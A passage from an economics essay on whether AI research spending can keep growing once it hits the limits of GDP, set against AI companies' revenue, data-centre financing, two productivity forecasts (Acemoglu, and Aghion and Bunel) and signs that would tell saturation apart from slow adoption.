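Faster economic growth hardly postpones the date either. If US output grew by 15.4% a year, as in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, spending would reach 10% of output only about five months later. For spending to stay a constant share of output, output would have to triple every year. Cunningham and colleagues list this among the best arguments against acceleration, using economist Basil Halperin's phrase "run out of GDP".

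Once AI research takes up the largest share of output the economy can support, its budget can grow only as fast as output. If output grows 2% a year, the budget doubles every 35 years, and research effort expands mostly because chips get cheaper. If output grows 15% a year, the budget doubles every five years. This funding limit will probably slow AI progress around 2030, and whether research picks up again will then depend on how fast the whole economy grows.

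Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic's expansion to argue that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. The table is consistent with this, since the total is still far below 1% of output. But if the total keeps growing tenfold every two years, it will reach an impossible share of output in about four years.

### From investors' money to AI's own income

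In the farming era, extra food directly fed extra people. But investors can pay for machine researchers before AI has produced any extra output, so the growth of AI research since 2023 doesn't show that the feedback from output to ideas is working.

Investors will not increase their funding of AI research forever. When they stop, research budgets can grow only as fast as the income from AI. If better models bring in enough by then to pay for the next, larger round of research, the loop is working. If they don't, research budgets stop growing and AI's contribution to growth starts to level off, however good the models already are.

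Anthropic has come much closer to covering its costs. As of December 2025, its optimistic projection for that year was a loss of $5.2 billion on revenue of $4.5 billion, according to Epoch AI. By the end of July 2026, its revenue had reportedly reached an annual rate of $65 billion, more than its compute bill of close to $40 billion. This comparison overstates the company's financial position, because the revenue includes the full price of sales through cloud platforms and the company has other costs besides compute. OpenAI's revenue was at an annual rate of just over $40 billion in August, less than the $50 billion it had committed to compute for the year.

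Capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, which build most of the data centres, has been growing by about 70% a year, while their operating cash flow has been growing by 23%. Epoch AI estimated that capital spending would overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026, after which these companies would have to draw on savings, borrow or issue shares to keep expanding at that speed. Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in a year (The Next Web, 2026).

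Borrowing is already filling the gap. The Bank of England estimates that large technology companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025 (Morningstar, *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat*, 2026). The Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warns that the financing is "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes stress in one area more likely to spread to others.

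Circular financing also makes the handover harder to see. If a chip maker invests in an AI company that then buys its chips, the investment comes back as sales. A start-up that buys AI with its investors' money also turns investment into AI revenue. Revenue from a hospital or an insurer that saves more with AI than it pays for it is better evidence, because the AI has produced extra output.

A fall in investors' confidence could also stop the expansion before anyone finds out whether AI can pay for itself. The Bank of England notes repeated swings in expectations about AI companies' earnings. If a downward swing cut off funding, research would slow, but it could resume later if income from AI kept growing.

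### Two forecasts of a one-time gain

The best-known forecasts of AI's effect on productivity are of a level effect. Daron Acemoglu of MIT published one in 2024, and Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel published another that year. Both used the same formula, which multiplies four numbers, and the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* lists their inputs side by side.

| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
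|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP from tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of those tasks worth automating | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Average cost saving on each | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of the value produced | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| **Gain in total factor productivity over ten years** | **0.66%** | **6.8%** | **10** |

No input differs between the two forecasts by more than a factor of three, but the differences all go in the same direction and multiply to a factor of ten. The gain is 0.07 percentage points a year in one forecast and 0.68 in the other. The MIT Stone Center points out that these yearly rates apply only to the ten years. Even the higher forecast adds only about half as much to growth as the one-time path in the first table, and both fall to zero when the decade ends.

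Aghion and Bunel's inputs currently look more accurate than Acemoglu's. Furman already attributes half a percentage point of US productivity to AI, which is a large part of what Acemoglu expected over a decade, though Furman's figure may include the effect of extra machines.

We can't use either forecast to judge whether the gain will level off, because levelling off is built into the formula. The formula has no term for research, so if AI took over all research tomorrow, it would include the wages saved but nothing the machines discovered. According to Carollo and colleagues, technologies that raise productivity for many years spread widely, lead to related inventions, and keep improving. The formula covers only the spread, with the technology's abilities fixed in advance.

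The formula could still help if economists kept updating its inputs. A new 5% gain every five years adds about one percentage point to annual growth while the gains continue, so a series of one-time increases in output can amount to faster growth. If the estimated share of affected tasks and the savings on each kept rising as models improved, the gain would not be a one-time event. If both stopped rising while models got better, that would be a good sign of saturation. A similar question about AI revenue, raised by You and Bye, is whether each increase in ability starts a new wave of adoption or AI as a whole saturates its market.

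### Slowdowns that would mislead

Slow adoption would look much like saturation, because growth would stall while AI kept improving. Furman told Feng that firms now use only a small part of what models can do, so they would have more to adopt even if models never improved again. Firms that adopted AI early offer a way to tell the two apart. If their output per worker keeps rising faster than their competitors', growth has stalled because other firms have yet to catch up. If their advantage stops growing after a few years even though they use the newest models, the gain from AI is probably running out.

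The statistics could also understate a real gain because they miss some of its benefits. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study that asked people how much money they would accept to give up AI chatbots. It found that the chatbots are worth substantially more to users than companies earn from them. If AI became nearly free, its share of spending would fall sharply even though its users gained.

Trammell argues in a blog post that the flaws people usually point out in GDP, such as its omission of free goods and health, can in principle be fixed. A deeper problem arises when people's tastes differ or when they spend their money differently as they get richer. GDP growth can then bear no relation to growth in prosperity, depending on which technologies arrive.

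Unmeasured benefits could hide a modest gain, but they are unlikely to hide an acceleration, as Nordhaus found for information technology. They also matter less for the feedback between ideas and growth than for people's lives, because a benefit that nobody pays for makes users better off but provides no money for chips for the next round of research.
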